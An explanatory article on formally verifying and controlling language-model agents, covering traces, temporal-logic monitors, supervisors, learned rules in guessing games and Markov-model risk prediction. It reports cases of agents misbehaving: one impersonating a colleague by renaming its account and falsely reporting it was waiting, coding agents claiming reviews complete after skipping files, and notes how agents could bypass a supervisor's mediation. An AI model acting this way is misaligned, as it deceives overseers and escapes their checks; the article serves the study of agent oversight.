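# Trustworthy and generalisable language-model agents: verifying and controlling what they do

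## Agents, traces and what can be promised about behaviour

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a large language model chooses actions, other software carries them out, and the results go back to the model so that it can choose again. Companies use such agents to write software, answer customers, search the web and operate business systems. Because agents can move money, delete files and send messages, whoever runs one would like to know in advance what it will and will not do. One approach is evaluation, which means running the agent many times and counting the failures. Another is formal methods, which means describing a system and its required behaviour mathematically and then proving that the system meets the requirements. Engineers use formal methods in aerospace, medical devices and other fields where failure is intolerable. Researchers are still studying whether such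 proofs can cover a system that contains a language model, and the answer depends a good deal on what one tries to prove.

### The agent loop and the trace

A language model by itself only produces text. *How tool use works*, from Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, explains how that text can lead to actions. The developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take. To use one, the model emits a *tool call*, a structured request containing the operation's name and arguments. Other code runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, which becomes input for the model's next request. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs this process itself, and "workflow" for those in which the programmer has fixed the path beforehand.

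The guide lists customer support, including refunds, as a natural use for agents. Suppose an agent that handles refunds has three tools: one looks up an order, one authenticates the customer (for example, by checking a code sent to their phone) and one pays a refund. The company's only rule is that the agent must authenticate the customer before issuing a refund. In a good run, a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model requests the order and the software returns it. The model asks the customer for the code and passes it to the authentication tool, which returns "success". The model then calls the refund tool, gets a confirmation and writes a polite reply.

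The ordered record of those actions and their results is the *trace* of the run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) write it as an alternating sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, …, x_T, where each x is a state of the agent and its surroundings, each a is an action and each o is what the agent observed as the result. They define a task as complete if the final state x_T meets the goal. *Policy-compliant* completion also requires that the agent had authority for every action and that the required invariants held wherever they applied. If an agent pays a refund before authenticating the customer, it still ends in the right final state, and only the order of events in the trace shows the breach.

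Their running example is a real run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. "Task failed" is an accurate verdict on this run, but it doesn't help anyone prevent the next such failure.

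Wang and colleagues took apart 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in this way. The faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs the trace already contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. (Claude did the annotation, one instance per trace, and rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the records, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

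### Why a clean test record is not a guarantee

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, independent of earlier steps. The chance that it completes 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 63%. That chance passes 50% at step 69.

The same arithmetic applies to test runs as well as steps. An agent that breaks the refund rule in one run out of a hundred will get through 100 independent tests without a violation about 37% of the time, and through 300 tests about 5% of the time. So 300 clean tests are decent evidence that the violation rate is below 1%, but almost none that it is below one in 100,000, which is closer to the rate that would matter to a firm paying out a million refunds a year. The tests also cover only the kinds of customer that somebody thought to simulate.

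Real agents' errors are not independent, and the chance of a wrong step depends heavily on whether the previous step was wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering this chance is 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, while in computer use it is 5.3% and 58.1%. If the average error rate is held at 1% per step but a wrong step follows a wrong step 40.4% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is about 46%, compared with 63% under independence. Fewer runs then contain errors, but those that do contain more errors on average. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, draws a similar conclusion. It treats independent error as a useful null model rather than a confirmed law, and finds that runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly, with a trigger that nobody can yet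 predict reliably.

Looking only at how a run ends doesn't help much either. In 84.1% of the failed runs behind the figures just given, the final step looked correct on its own.

In formal methods, a *guarantee* is a proved statement about behaviour that holds whenever its listed assumptions hold. It covers every trace the assumptions allow, including those nobody has tested, but only for the property someone wrote down. If an assumption is false, the guarantee no longer applies.

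### Safety and liveness

To prove anything about traces one first needs a *specification*, a precise statement of which traces are acceptable. Specifications contain two quite different sorts of demand. A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens: no refund before authentication. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens: every customer with a valid claim gets a refund. ("Safety" here is a technical term, much narrower than its everyday use in discussions of AI.)

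Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions now in general use. They consider infinite executions and treat a program that stops as repeating its last state for ever.

- P is a safety property if every execution that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies P.

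A violation of a safety property therefore occurs at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite number of steps. However long the customer has waited, the refund may still come at the next step. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For the proof, let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every execution except those that are in S but not in P. Then P is the intersection of S and L. If L were not a liveness property, some finite beginning would have all its continuations in S but outside P. Removing those continuations from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of S.

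A program that watches an agent's trace can catch a safety violation when it happens, and one that can refuse actions can often prevent it. But refusing actions cannot bring about the good outcomes that liveness requires. An agent that does nothing satisfies the refund rule, which is why *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, uses as its main measure the *safe success rate*, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly and without violating the specification. A common technique is to turn a liveness property into a safety property by adding a deadline. For example, "the customer gets an answer eventually" becomes "the customer gets an answer within 20 steps", so any failure is visible at step 20.

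### The refund rule in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a notation for properties of this kind. Its original use was for programs that run for ever. An agent's run ends, and De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study the version of the logic for traces that do. A formula is true or false at a given position in the trace. Besides the usual "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), it can contain four temporal operators:

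- ○φ: there is a next position, and φ holds there.
- ◇φ (eventually): φ holds now or at some later position before the trace ends.
- □φ (always): φ holds now and at every later position up to the end.
- φ U ψ (until): ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that.

Let *auth* mean that the authentication tool has just returned success, and *refund* that the refund tool has just paid out, with one event per position. The obvious first attempt at the rule is ¬*refund* U *auth*: no refund until authentication. This turns out to demand too much. A customer who only wants to know the opening hours never authenticates, so the formula is false for a perfectly innocent run. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a property that mixes the two kinds, and the liveness half ("authentication eventually happens") is what does the damage here. Adding an alternative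 removes it:

(¬*refund* U *auth*) ∨ □¬*refund*

The rule holds if no refund comes before authentication, or if no refund comes at all. De Giacomo and Vardi's general pattern for preconditions gives a second way to write it, □(○*refund* → *authenticated*), which means that whenever the next event is a refund, the customer must have the status "authenticated" now. The two versions agree if the status never lapses, but if it expires after ten minutes, they differ and the company has to decide which one it meant.

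Every formula of this logic translates into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the trace one event at a time. The refund rule needs three states:

```
                  auth
  start: WAITING ------> CLEARED
            |
            | refund
            v
         VIOLATED

  An event with no arrow leaves the state unchanged.
```

In the good run, the automaton stays in WAITING during the order lookup, moves to CLEARED at authentication, and remains there through the refund. If the refund comes first, the automaton moves to VIOLATED and stays there even if authentication follows. A trace *conforms* to the rule if it ends in WAITING or CLEARED. A *monitor* is a program that runs this automaton alongside the agent and reports the result. It only has to remember which of the three states the automaton is in, however long the run gets, and it needs no access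 to the language model's internals.

The formula contains no names or amounts, so an agent could authenticate Anna and refund Boris without leaving CLEARED. A usable version needs a separate copy of the automaton for each customer, or some other way to compare the arguments of the calls. The logic also describes only the events that occur. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that it can express "if the action happens, its precondition held" but not "if the precondition holds, the action is possible". Guaranteeing that an authenticated customer *can* always get a refund therefore requires a different formalism.

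Rules borrowed from the older literature can also mislead, because some formulas have a different meaning on finite traces. For example, □◇φ means that φ recurs forever on an infinite trace, but only that φ holds at the last position of a finite one.

### Verifiable, controllable, reliable

People often run these three words together, so it is worth fixing what each means.

*Verifiability* is the degree to which a procedure can check a stated property of behaviour without relying on the agent's own word. The refund rule is highly verifiable, provided that *auth* comes from the authentication tool's response. If the monitor instead looked for a statement such as "I have verified your identity" in the model's output, it would be checking the model's account of itself, which is often wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a study of coding agents asked to review a set of files. In 68% of runs the agent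 skipped some files, and in four out of five of those runs it either reported that the review was complete or did not mention the omission. A rule such as "be fair to the customer" is much less verifiable, because no tool response can establish whether the agent followed it.

"Controllability" has two senses. *Steerability* is whether inputs can bring the model's output to a desired value, for example whether any instruction makes the model ask for authentication before it does anything else. *Supervisory controllability* is whether a *supervisor*, a program that may refuse some of the agent's actions, can keep the system within the specification just by refusing them, whatever else happens. The refund rule meets this condition because the supervisor can refuse the refund call. A rule that customers must never type a card number into the chat does not, because the supervisor cannot refuse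 an event that the customer causes. A supervisor may be able to keep a system within its specification even if the model cannot be steered.

*Reliability* is a measure of how consistently an agent succeeds and follows the rules over repeated runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times, on general-assistant tasks and on a customer-service simulation with refunds and identity checks. One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds at a task four times out of five scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Consistency was low across all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months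 in which accuracy rose a lot. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary the order, so two runs with the same three tool calls can differ in whether they follow a rule about order.

A highly reliable agent can also behave badly. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. For example, an agent that refunds strangers on every run is in one sense consistent.

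### Before, during and after the run

The timing of a check determines what it can achieve. Dantas and colleagues sort the 38 studies in their review by this timing. Fifteen check a plan before the agent executes any of it, eight check during the run, six check afterwards, and nine have no set time for the check.

Only checking beforehand can reject a whole plan before anything irreversible happens, but it requires a whole plan, and the refund agent does not have one because its second step depends on the customer's reply. Checking during the run works without a plan because it examines each action as it comes, but it cannot examine actions that the model has not yet requested. If the automaton above reads events after they occur, it will correctly report VIOLATED, but only after the money has been sent. If it receives each tool call *before* the software executes it, and the software drops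 any call that would lead to VIOLATED, the monitor becomes a supervisor.

Checking a run after it ends cannot prevent failures in that run, though it can help with audits and with learning what went wrong. It also supports only weak conclusions about the next run. *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* (Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero, 2026) argues that even if an agent appears to have followed a protocol so far, nothing ensures that it will do so in future turns. The paper proposes questioning the agent directly or observing its conversation with a human, translating its assertions into logical formulas, and testing whether those formulas contradict the protocol or the required properties. It is a position paper and contains no experiment. The test would catch an agent that contradicts itself, but an agent that makes false, mutually consistent statements could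 pass unless the required properties ruled those statements out.

### Three things a guarantee can be about

The claim "the agent will never refund an unauthenticated customer" could mean any of three things, some of which are much harder to prove than others.

It may be a claim about **the model's choices**, that the language model never *requests* a refund before authentication, whatever the conversation. Proving this would require reasoning about a neural network over every text a customer might write.

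A promise about behaviour may concern **the actions let through**, for example that no refund call runs before a successful authentication, whatever the model requests. The supervisor enforces this, and the proof requires no facts about the model. It does require *complete mediation*, the condition that no consequential action can bypass the supervisor. If the agent also has a tool for issuing store credit, or can run arbitrary commands on a machine that holds the payment password, the proof remains valid but the agent can get around the protection. The result carries over to a new model without further work, but to a new set of tools only after someone has checked mediation again.

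The claim may instead be about **the state of the world**, for example that no money reaches anyone but the rightful customer. This holds only if the authentication tool correctly identifies who is on the other end, the thief doesn't have the customer's phone, and the payment service does what its responses indicate. The last assumption fails more often than one might expect. If the confirmation of a refund gets lost on the network, the trace contains an error message although the money has left, and an agent that sensibly tries again pays twice. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which naive retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. Each of those retries could come after a valid authentication, so the company can lose money even when the agent follows the refund rule.

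### The argument that agents need formal methods

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for bringing proofs into this area in *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Language models are adaptable but produce plausible falsehoods and can't guarantee correctness, while formal methods are rigorous but hard to learn and to apply to changing everyday tasks. They argue that a trustworthy agent needs both because each makes up for what the other lacks. They also argue that the alternatives fall short. Reasoning in natural language doesn't guarantee correctness, and retrieving documents improves a model's facts without making its deductions sound. Traditional expert systems cope badly with incomplete knowledge because they treat anything not stated as false.

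Their worked example is a car that must never lock its own key inside. They asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to turn a description of the car into a formal model. A *model checker*, a program that searches the possible states of a system for violations, then found a sequence of operations that ended with the key locked in the car. Given that sequence, the language model added the missing condition that the door must be open when the driver leaves the key, and the new version passed. The machine-found counterexample helped correct the formal model, but the proof is about a description of a car and covers only the one property that somebody thought to state.

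Zhang and colleagues describe several obstacles to formal verification. Exhaustive search through a system's states becomes impractical as the system grows. Some aspects of a system are hard to formalise, especially in unpredictable surroundings, and writing specifications and proofs takes scarce expertise and a lot of labour. They name three further obstacles to verifying language models themselves: the same input can produce different outputs, there are far too many possible inputs to check them all, and formal languages cannot express much of what people want from a model's use of language. For the long term, they suggest monitoring formal properties at run time, which they place between testing and verification.

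The three obstacles all stand in the way of guarantees about the model's choices, and the suggested run-time monitoring checks the model's outputs without proving anything about those choices. The paper therefore makes a good case for using formal methods around a language model, but a much weaker one for expecting proofs about the model itself. Its evidence is also too weak to justify the word "require", since it consists of illustrations and a prototype, with no comparison against agents that had other safeguards. A year later, Dantas and colleagues still gave the lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of nine principal claims in the field, mostly because each claim rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain.

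## Learned if-then rules: the Bosch experiment with two guessing games

An agent is easier to check if it acts on rules that a person can read. In December 2025, Gürsun, a researcher at Bosch, published a framework in which an agent learns such rules from its own past runs. Under the framework, an agent is trustworthy if its behaviour is both reliable and verifiable, which here means that each action can be compared with an explicit rule or constraint. Gürsun tested the framework on two guessing games, which are simple enough to show where the rules help and where they provide no guarantees.

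In each game, as in reinforcement learning, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. The framework adds three components to the language model.

- The *task profiler* classifies the game and picks a strategy for reasoning and another for producing output.
- The *reasoning module* reads the records of past runs and extracts rules of the form "if the observation looks like this, take that action".
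- The *generation module* makes sure that the output is valid, either by checking what the model wrote or by having code construct a valid output instead.

### One turn of the algorithm

Wordle, the second game, is the best illustration. The player has six attempts to guess a secret five-letter word. After each guess, a letter turns green if it is in the right place, yellow if it belongs elsewhere in the word, and grey if the word does not contain it. In an example from *Rank One Approximation as a Strategy for Wordle* (Bonthron, 2022), the secret word is MATHS and the guess is MARCH, so M and A turn green, H turns yellow, and R and C turn grey. After receiving this feedback, the agent takes its next turn roughly as follows.

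1. The agent looks for a learned rule whose condition matches the observation.
2. The model proposes a guess, say MARSH.
3. The validity check compares the guess with all the feedback so far. MARSH fails twice, because it contains an R and because it puts the H back in fifth place.
4. The fallback goes through the possible words, keeps those that fit (MATHS and MASHY, for instance) and returns one of them.
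5. The game replies with new feedback and a reward, which go into the record of the run.

After each *epoch*, a batch of 20 runs, the profiler re-analyses the task and the reasoning module analyses the successful runs. It proposes new rules and tests the existing ones against the new records. The experiment lasted 30 epochs and used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Gürsun compared this guided agent with two baselines that used the same model without the framework, one with examples of successful past runs in its prompt and one without.

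### The number game

In the first game, the agent has 15 turns to find a hidden number between 0 and 10,000. It gets noisy hints, with a noise scale of 1000 × 0.2^*t* at turn *t*. The last column below gives the chance that the hint, rounded to a whole number, is exactly right, assuming the noise is normally distributed with that scale as its standard deviation.

| *t* | Scale of the noise | Chance that the rounded hint is right |
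|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 200 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 40 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 88% |
| 6 | 0.064 | practically 100% |

So the one rule worth learning was to ignore the early hints and, from about *t* = 5, guess whatever the hint is. An agent that knows this should win with more than half of its turns left.

Only the guided agent improved consistently over the 30 epochs, and it levelled off at a higher average reward than either baseline. Its first rules referred to particular values from past runs, so they were useless for a new hidden number. Later rules were more general. The reward dipped at epochs 8, 11 and 13 as the agent tried them out, and the rules stayed the same after epoch 15.

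The guided agent's average reward also had narrower confidence intervals, which Gürsun uses as evidence of reliability. An agent that consistently failed would also have narrow intervals, so they support this only when combined with the higher average.

The baseline with examples learned nothing, which is a little surprising because it also had successful runs to look at. The advantage of written rules over raw records may not extend to stronger models. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of carrying experience from one attempt to the next in 20 new text games with hidden rules. With Kimi K3, keeping the full record of earlier attempts did at least as well on every measure as methods that distil the record into lessons. With Claude Opus 5, the result was mixed, and a method that rewrites its own instructions reached the highest scores.

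### Wordle and the fallback

For Wordle, the profiler classified the game as cumulative and constraint-heavy, and selected code to generate the guesses. Gürsun switched on the generation module only after epoch 10, so that the first ten epochs would test the reasoning module alone. Most of the improvement came from the generation module. The baselines often restated the constraints correctly and then proposed a guess that broke them.

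The same failure occurs outside Wordle. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and write down their estimated chance of winning, the odds, the betting rule and their decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance at 0.42 and the odds at 0.167, and correctly stated a rule under which it should raise. It then decided to call because the hand seemed marginal. Errors of this kind, in which the inputs are sound and the rule is correct but the decision doesn't follow, made up a third of the model's interpretable errors. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Code that compares the two numbers would not make this error, which is a reason to apply such rules in code instead of leaving them to the model.

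Wordle's fallback could in principle guarantee that every guess sent to the game fits all the feedback so far. The proof would need to assume that the check is correct, that mediation is complete, and that the enumeration always finds a valid word. As with the refund supervisor, none of these assumptions concerns the language model. The third is easy to satisfy because the secret word fits all the feedback, so there is always a valid guess as long as the word list contains the secret word.

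In the experiment, the agent corrected on average over 60% of its invalid outputs within the same turn. It would have corrected all of them if the three assumptions had held, so the check, the word list or the code that connects them to the agent must have had a gap. Gürsun's conclusion that the guided agent "eliminates constraint violations" describes what the design could achieve better than what the experiment measured.

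Bonthron simulated a Wordle player with no language model and no strategy, which guessed at random among the words that fit the feedback. It won 88.2% of games. Neither of Gürsun's baselines was a player of this kind, so it is hard to tell whether the language model added anything to the fallback.

In the number game, code can enforce little more than that a guess is a whole number between 0 and 10,000. No check can show that a guess is good before it is made. The code therefore doesn't guarantee the improvement in this game, which was measured with only one model.

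Wordle is also convenient because its constraints are known exactly and a programmer can write the check in a few lines. For other tasks, someone has to produce a check first. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the model Gemini 2.5 Flash write one for each of 145 text games, revising the code whenever the game rejected a move that the check had accepted. In test runs, all moves were legal in every game. When the model then played 16 single-player games with these checks, it still made some illegal moves in seven of them. In a sliding-tile puzzle, 96.6% of moves were legal, up from 84.7% without the check. A check learned from examples can be wrong in situations the examples didn't cover, and any guarantee that depends on it then fails.

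Many rules also can't be handled this way. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that turns users' corrections of a coding agent into lasting rules, uses code to check a rule only if the rule is unconditional and directly computable. A language model checks rules that need interpretation. Clear rules with no reliable check remain in the prompt as guidance, and ambiguous ones stay inactive. All these rules are readable, but only the computable ones can give the kind of guarantee that Wordle's fallback could. The fallback also works on finished guesses, whereas other systems, such as Agent-C, enforce constraints while the model is still writing.

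### The two ratios

Gürsun measures verifiability with two ratios. The *reasoning consistency ratio* is the share of turns in which the agent correctly applies a learned rule whose condition matches the observation. It rose steadily in the number game, apart from dips while the agent was testing new rules. The *constraint-compliance ratio*, used for Wordle, is the share of turns in which the output satisfies every constraint from the feedback so far.

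Both are averages over turns, so even a high ratio can leave many whole runs with a lapse somewhere in them.

An agent can also score 100% on the consistency ratio with a bad rule. In one of the games that Li and colleagues designed, the player combines ingredients to make gems. One agent tried a combination, failed, and added to its own instructions a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. Anyone could read the rule and confirm that the agent was obeying it, but obeying it prevented the agent from discovering that it was false. Gürsun's module protects against this somewhat by testing rules on new runs, but those runs are weak evidence about actions that the rules discourage.

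A high ratio also doesn't show that the rule caused the action. A model that just copies the latest hint complies with "late in the game, guess the hint" whether or not the rule is in its prompt. Testing for causation requires altering the rule and checking whether the behaviour changes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with four frameworks for learning from experience in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. When they scrambled or emptied the raw records of past runs, performance usually fell sharply, except on questions that the model could answer from general knowledge. When they corrupted the distilled lessons or replaced them with irrelevant ones, performance often changed little. In one framework, which supplies only distilled lessons, removing them lowered success on web tasks, but replacing them with meaningless symbols made hardly any difference.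 The agent apparently benefited much more from having some text there than from its content. A person who reads such lessons to predict what the agent will do next could therefore be badly misled.

The constraint-compliance ratio doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the output. But it doesn't measure how good a guess is. A word may fit all the feedback and still be a poor choice, for example when it could eliminate only one of eight remaining candidates. The ratio also counts valid words from the fallback and the model equally, so it measures the combined system rather than the model alone.

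### How far the rules generalise

Gürsun reports that the rules became more general, and within the number game they did, moving from particular values to patterns that recur in every run. But a rule about late hints is useless in Wordle, and the experiment did not test whether rules learned in one task help in another. Even a small change to the number game could make the rules fail. If the noise scale were multiplied by 0.9 each turn instead of 0.2, it would still be above 200 on the last turn, and an agent that trusted late hints would lose almost every time.

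Other researchers have tested whether such rules transfer, with uneven results. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also learns if-then rules from an agent's runs, but does so by comparing failed runs with known correct solutions. It keeps a rule only if the failures it corrects justify its length. On one test of multi-step tool use, the rules raised a small model's accuracy from 35.1% to 43.1% on questions about tools that had not appeared in training. On another test, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 48.5%. Rules learned from the small model's mistakes mostly helped larger models too, though GPT-4o did slightly worse with them on the first test. These gains are useful, but the small model still failed more than half of the questions on both tests, so the rules are far from a guarantee of correct behaviour.

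Rules can also do harm outside the task they came from. In the household simulations used by *MetaDecomp* (2026), an agent learned to find an object, pick it up and put it somewhere. It then applied the same procedure to tasks that required cooling the object first, and skipped the cooling. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, found something similar with written instructions for handling PDF files. Instructions refined on project managers' tasks improved results on those tasks by 11.7 points, and instructions refined on data scientists' tasks improved theirs by 6.2. Swapping the two sets between the roles lowered results by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Omitting a step because the original task never needed it is especially worrying when the rule exists to enforce that step, as with "authenticate before refunding".

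It can also be hard to notice that a rule has stopped working. In the number game with slower noise, every guess would still be a valid number and the agent would still be following its rule, so both ratios could stay at 100% while it lost. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied this problem in five domains, including arcade games and the management of a simulated online service. Language-model agents wrote programs to do the tasks, along with checks on the assumptions behind the programs' rules. The researchers then changed the environment but kept the tasks feasible. In four of the five domains, the checks missed at least half of the resulting failures. In three of those four, a crude alarm that went off when successes fell below half their usual number missed fewer than 10%. In the fourth, which involved compiling a daily report, the program could not observe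 whether its report was correct.

Part of the problem was that the original instructions didn't include the purpose of the checks. With instructions stating that only a broken check would call the agent back, OpenAI's Codex wrote new programs whose checks missed 6% of failures in one arcade game, down from 69%. Given the same explanation, three open models still wrote checks that missed between 84% and 100%.

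## Predicting violations from Markov models of an agent

The check in Wordle gives a yes or no about a single action, but some violations build up over several actions that are each allowed by the rules. A household agent may turn on the stove and may walk to the front door to fetch a parcel, but if it stays away too long, the pan boils dry. A monitor that reports the violation when it happens is too late to prevent it, and a supervisor that never lets the agent leave the kitchen with the stove on would block many harmless trips. A better supervisor would estimate how likely the present situation is to end in a violation. Markov models can provide this estimate, either by calculation from the known rules of an environment or by learning from past runs.

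### Markov chains, decision processes and their logic

A *Markov chain* models a system's behaviour as a set of states, with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system reached it. This is called the *Markov property*.

Take an agent that starts in a state called Working. From there it finishes with probability 0.7 or becomes Risky with probability 0.3. From Risky it returns to Working with probability 0.6 or violates its specification with probability 0.4. Let *w* and *r* be the probabilities of an eventual violation from Working and from Risky. Then

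*w* = 0.3*r*  and  *r* = 0.4 + 0.6*w*.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *r* = 0.4 + 0.18*r*, so *r* is about 0.49 and *w* about 0.15. The risk in Risky is higher than 0.4 because an agent that returns to Working can become Risky again. A monitor that stops the agent when the risk exceeds 0.3 therefore lets it continue in Working and stops it in Risky. This prevents every violation but lowers the share of runs that finish from 85% to 70%, because about half of the runs it stops would have finished without a violation.

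A *Markov decision process* adds a choice of actions in each state, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *memoryless deterministic* policy assigns one action to each state. Once the policy is fixed, the decision process becomes a Markov chain. Without a fixed policy, one can still calculate the highest and lowest probabilities of an outcome across all policies.

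*Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) expresses requirements on such probabilities, using the temporal operators introduced earlier. For example, P≤0.1(◇ *violated*) requires that the probability of an eventual violation is at most 0.1, which the agent above does not satisfy when it starts in Working. P≥0.6(¬*risky* U *finished*) requires a probability of at least 0.6 that the agent finishes without ever becoming Risky, which it does satisfy. A *probabilistic model checker* such as Storm or PRISM takes a chain and a formula and solves equations like the two above for all the states at once. It calculates the probability for the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, whereas simulation estimates it from a sample of runs.

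### Checking every choice in a known world

A small artificial world has a finite number of possible prompts, so we can find out what a language model will choose by trying them all. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that does this.

1. The user describes the environment as a Markov decision process and the requirement as a PCTL formula.
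2. An encoder turns the starting state into a prompt, which explains the task, gives the current values and asks for the name of one action.
3. The language model answers, and a parser extracts the action. If the answer contains no valid action, the parser can substitute a default.
4. The tool adds to the chain only those states to which this action can lead. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for each new state until no new ones appear.
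5. Storm calculates the probability in the requirement.

The fourth step keeps the work manageable because the tool queries the model only about states that the model's choices can reach. The method treats the language model as a black box, so it works for any architecture.

They tried it on three standard tasks with five small open models running on one computer. A taxi has to avoid running out of fuel. A walker on a frozen lake, represented as a four-by-four grid, has to reach a goal without falling into any of four holes. The walker moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. A trader has to increase a small amount of capital without going bankrupt. For comparison, they used policies trained on each task by reinforcement learning.

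| Task | Failure | Probability of failure, language models | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | empty tank | 0 for two models, 1 for three | 0 |
| Frozen lake | falling into water | 0.96 to 0.98 for four models, 0 for Mistral | 0.18 |
| Stock market | bankruptcy | 0 for three models, 0.15 for Llama 3.2, no result for DeepSeek-R1 within five hours | 0 |

Some of the zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Mistral's choices on the frozen lake reach only four squares, while even the shortest route to the goal passes through seven. It never falls in because it never leaves those four squares, much like the refund agent that satisfies its rule by doing nothing. DeepSeek-R1 produced two invalid actions in the taxi task, so its zero may be partly due to the parser's defaults.

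Newer models do far better on the same kind of task. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro the full description of each environment and had them write out, number by number, the weights of a small neural network that would choose the actions. Storm then checked each network. All 18 networks, across versions of the same three tasks, achieved the highest probability of success that any policy could, which is 0.822 on the frozen lake.

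### Why the policy must be memoryless and repeatable

The 2025 tool sends one prompt for each state and records one action. If the prompt also contained the history of the run, the model might choose different actions on two visits to the same state, and the chain would need a separate state for every history. On the frozen lake, the number of histories is unlimited because the walker can slip back and forth any number of times. Most practical agents do use their history. The refund agent, for instance, needs the customer's earlier messages.

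The model must give the same answer in use as the one recorded during the check. If it chose "left" during the check but chooses "down" one time in fifty in use, the chain lacks a transition that the real system has. Gross and colleagues prevented this by fixing the random seeds of their locally run models, which isn't always possible with a commercial cloud service. Gross warns that cloud models may give varying answers even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always selects the most likely next token. Having the model write a network avoids this problem, since the network's weights stay the same once written.

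Another solution is to include the model's randomness in the chain. The software that Gross and colleagues used to run the models did not give access to next-token probabilities. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) had these probabilities for two small specialised models, one of which plans manufacturing steps. Their method follows every continuation above a cut-off and adds up the probability of everything it leaves out. Suppose 90% of the probability leads to outputs known to be good, 4% leads to outputs known to be bad, and the method leaves out 6%. The true probability of a good output then lies between 90% and 96%. A version of the planning model with 100% accuracy on its test set still gave over 9% of its probability to outputs that it never produces when it always takes the most likely token. A positive probability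 of a violation proves that one is possible, but a probability of zero doesn't rule one out, because it could be among the continuations left out. The two models also produce a single sequence and do not act in an environment, where the possible results of each action would multiply the branches to follow.

The 2025 method therefore gives a guarantee about a language model's choices, which is rare. The guarantee holds for one model with one encoder, one parser and fixed seeds. It applies to the world only to the extent that the decision process describes the world correctly.

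### Learning the chain from past runs

Nobody has a complete decision process for a real kitchen, so ProbGuard, a monitor first titled *Pro2Guard* (2025), learns a Markov chain from recorded runs. Wang and Wei (2025) describe three stages in *ProbGuard*.

The first is *abstraction*, in which an expert chooses a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety. For the stove, the questions are whether it is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the agent has been away longer than the permitted time. The answers make up the state, so two situations with the same three answers count as the same state, whatever else differs. Three questions give at most eight states. The expert also marks impossible transitions, such as a car completing its journey after a collision.

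The second stage estimates the probability of each transition by counting. In the stove example, the agent left the state "in the kitchen, stove off" 184 times, and 31 of those times it moved to "in the kitchen, stove on", which gives a probability of 16.85%. Plain counts give probability zero to any transition that has not happened yet. To avoid this, ProbGuard can add one imaginary observation of every transition that the expert considers possible. If the agent left a state *N* times, *n* of them to a particular next state, and *k* next states are possible, the estimate becomes (*n* + 1)/(*N* + *k*). For an agent that passed through Working 37 times without ever going straight to a violation, the estimated probability of that transition would be 1/40, or 2.5%.

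In the third stage, the monitor finds the current state at each step and looks up the probability that the run will stay safe from there. If this is below a threshold, the monitor can stop the agent or add a warning to the model's prompt with the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. The model may ignore the warning, since it still chooses the next action.

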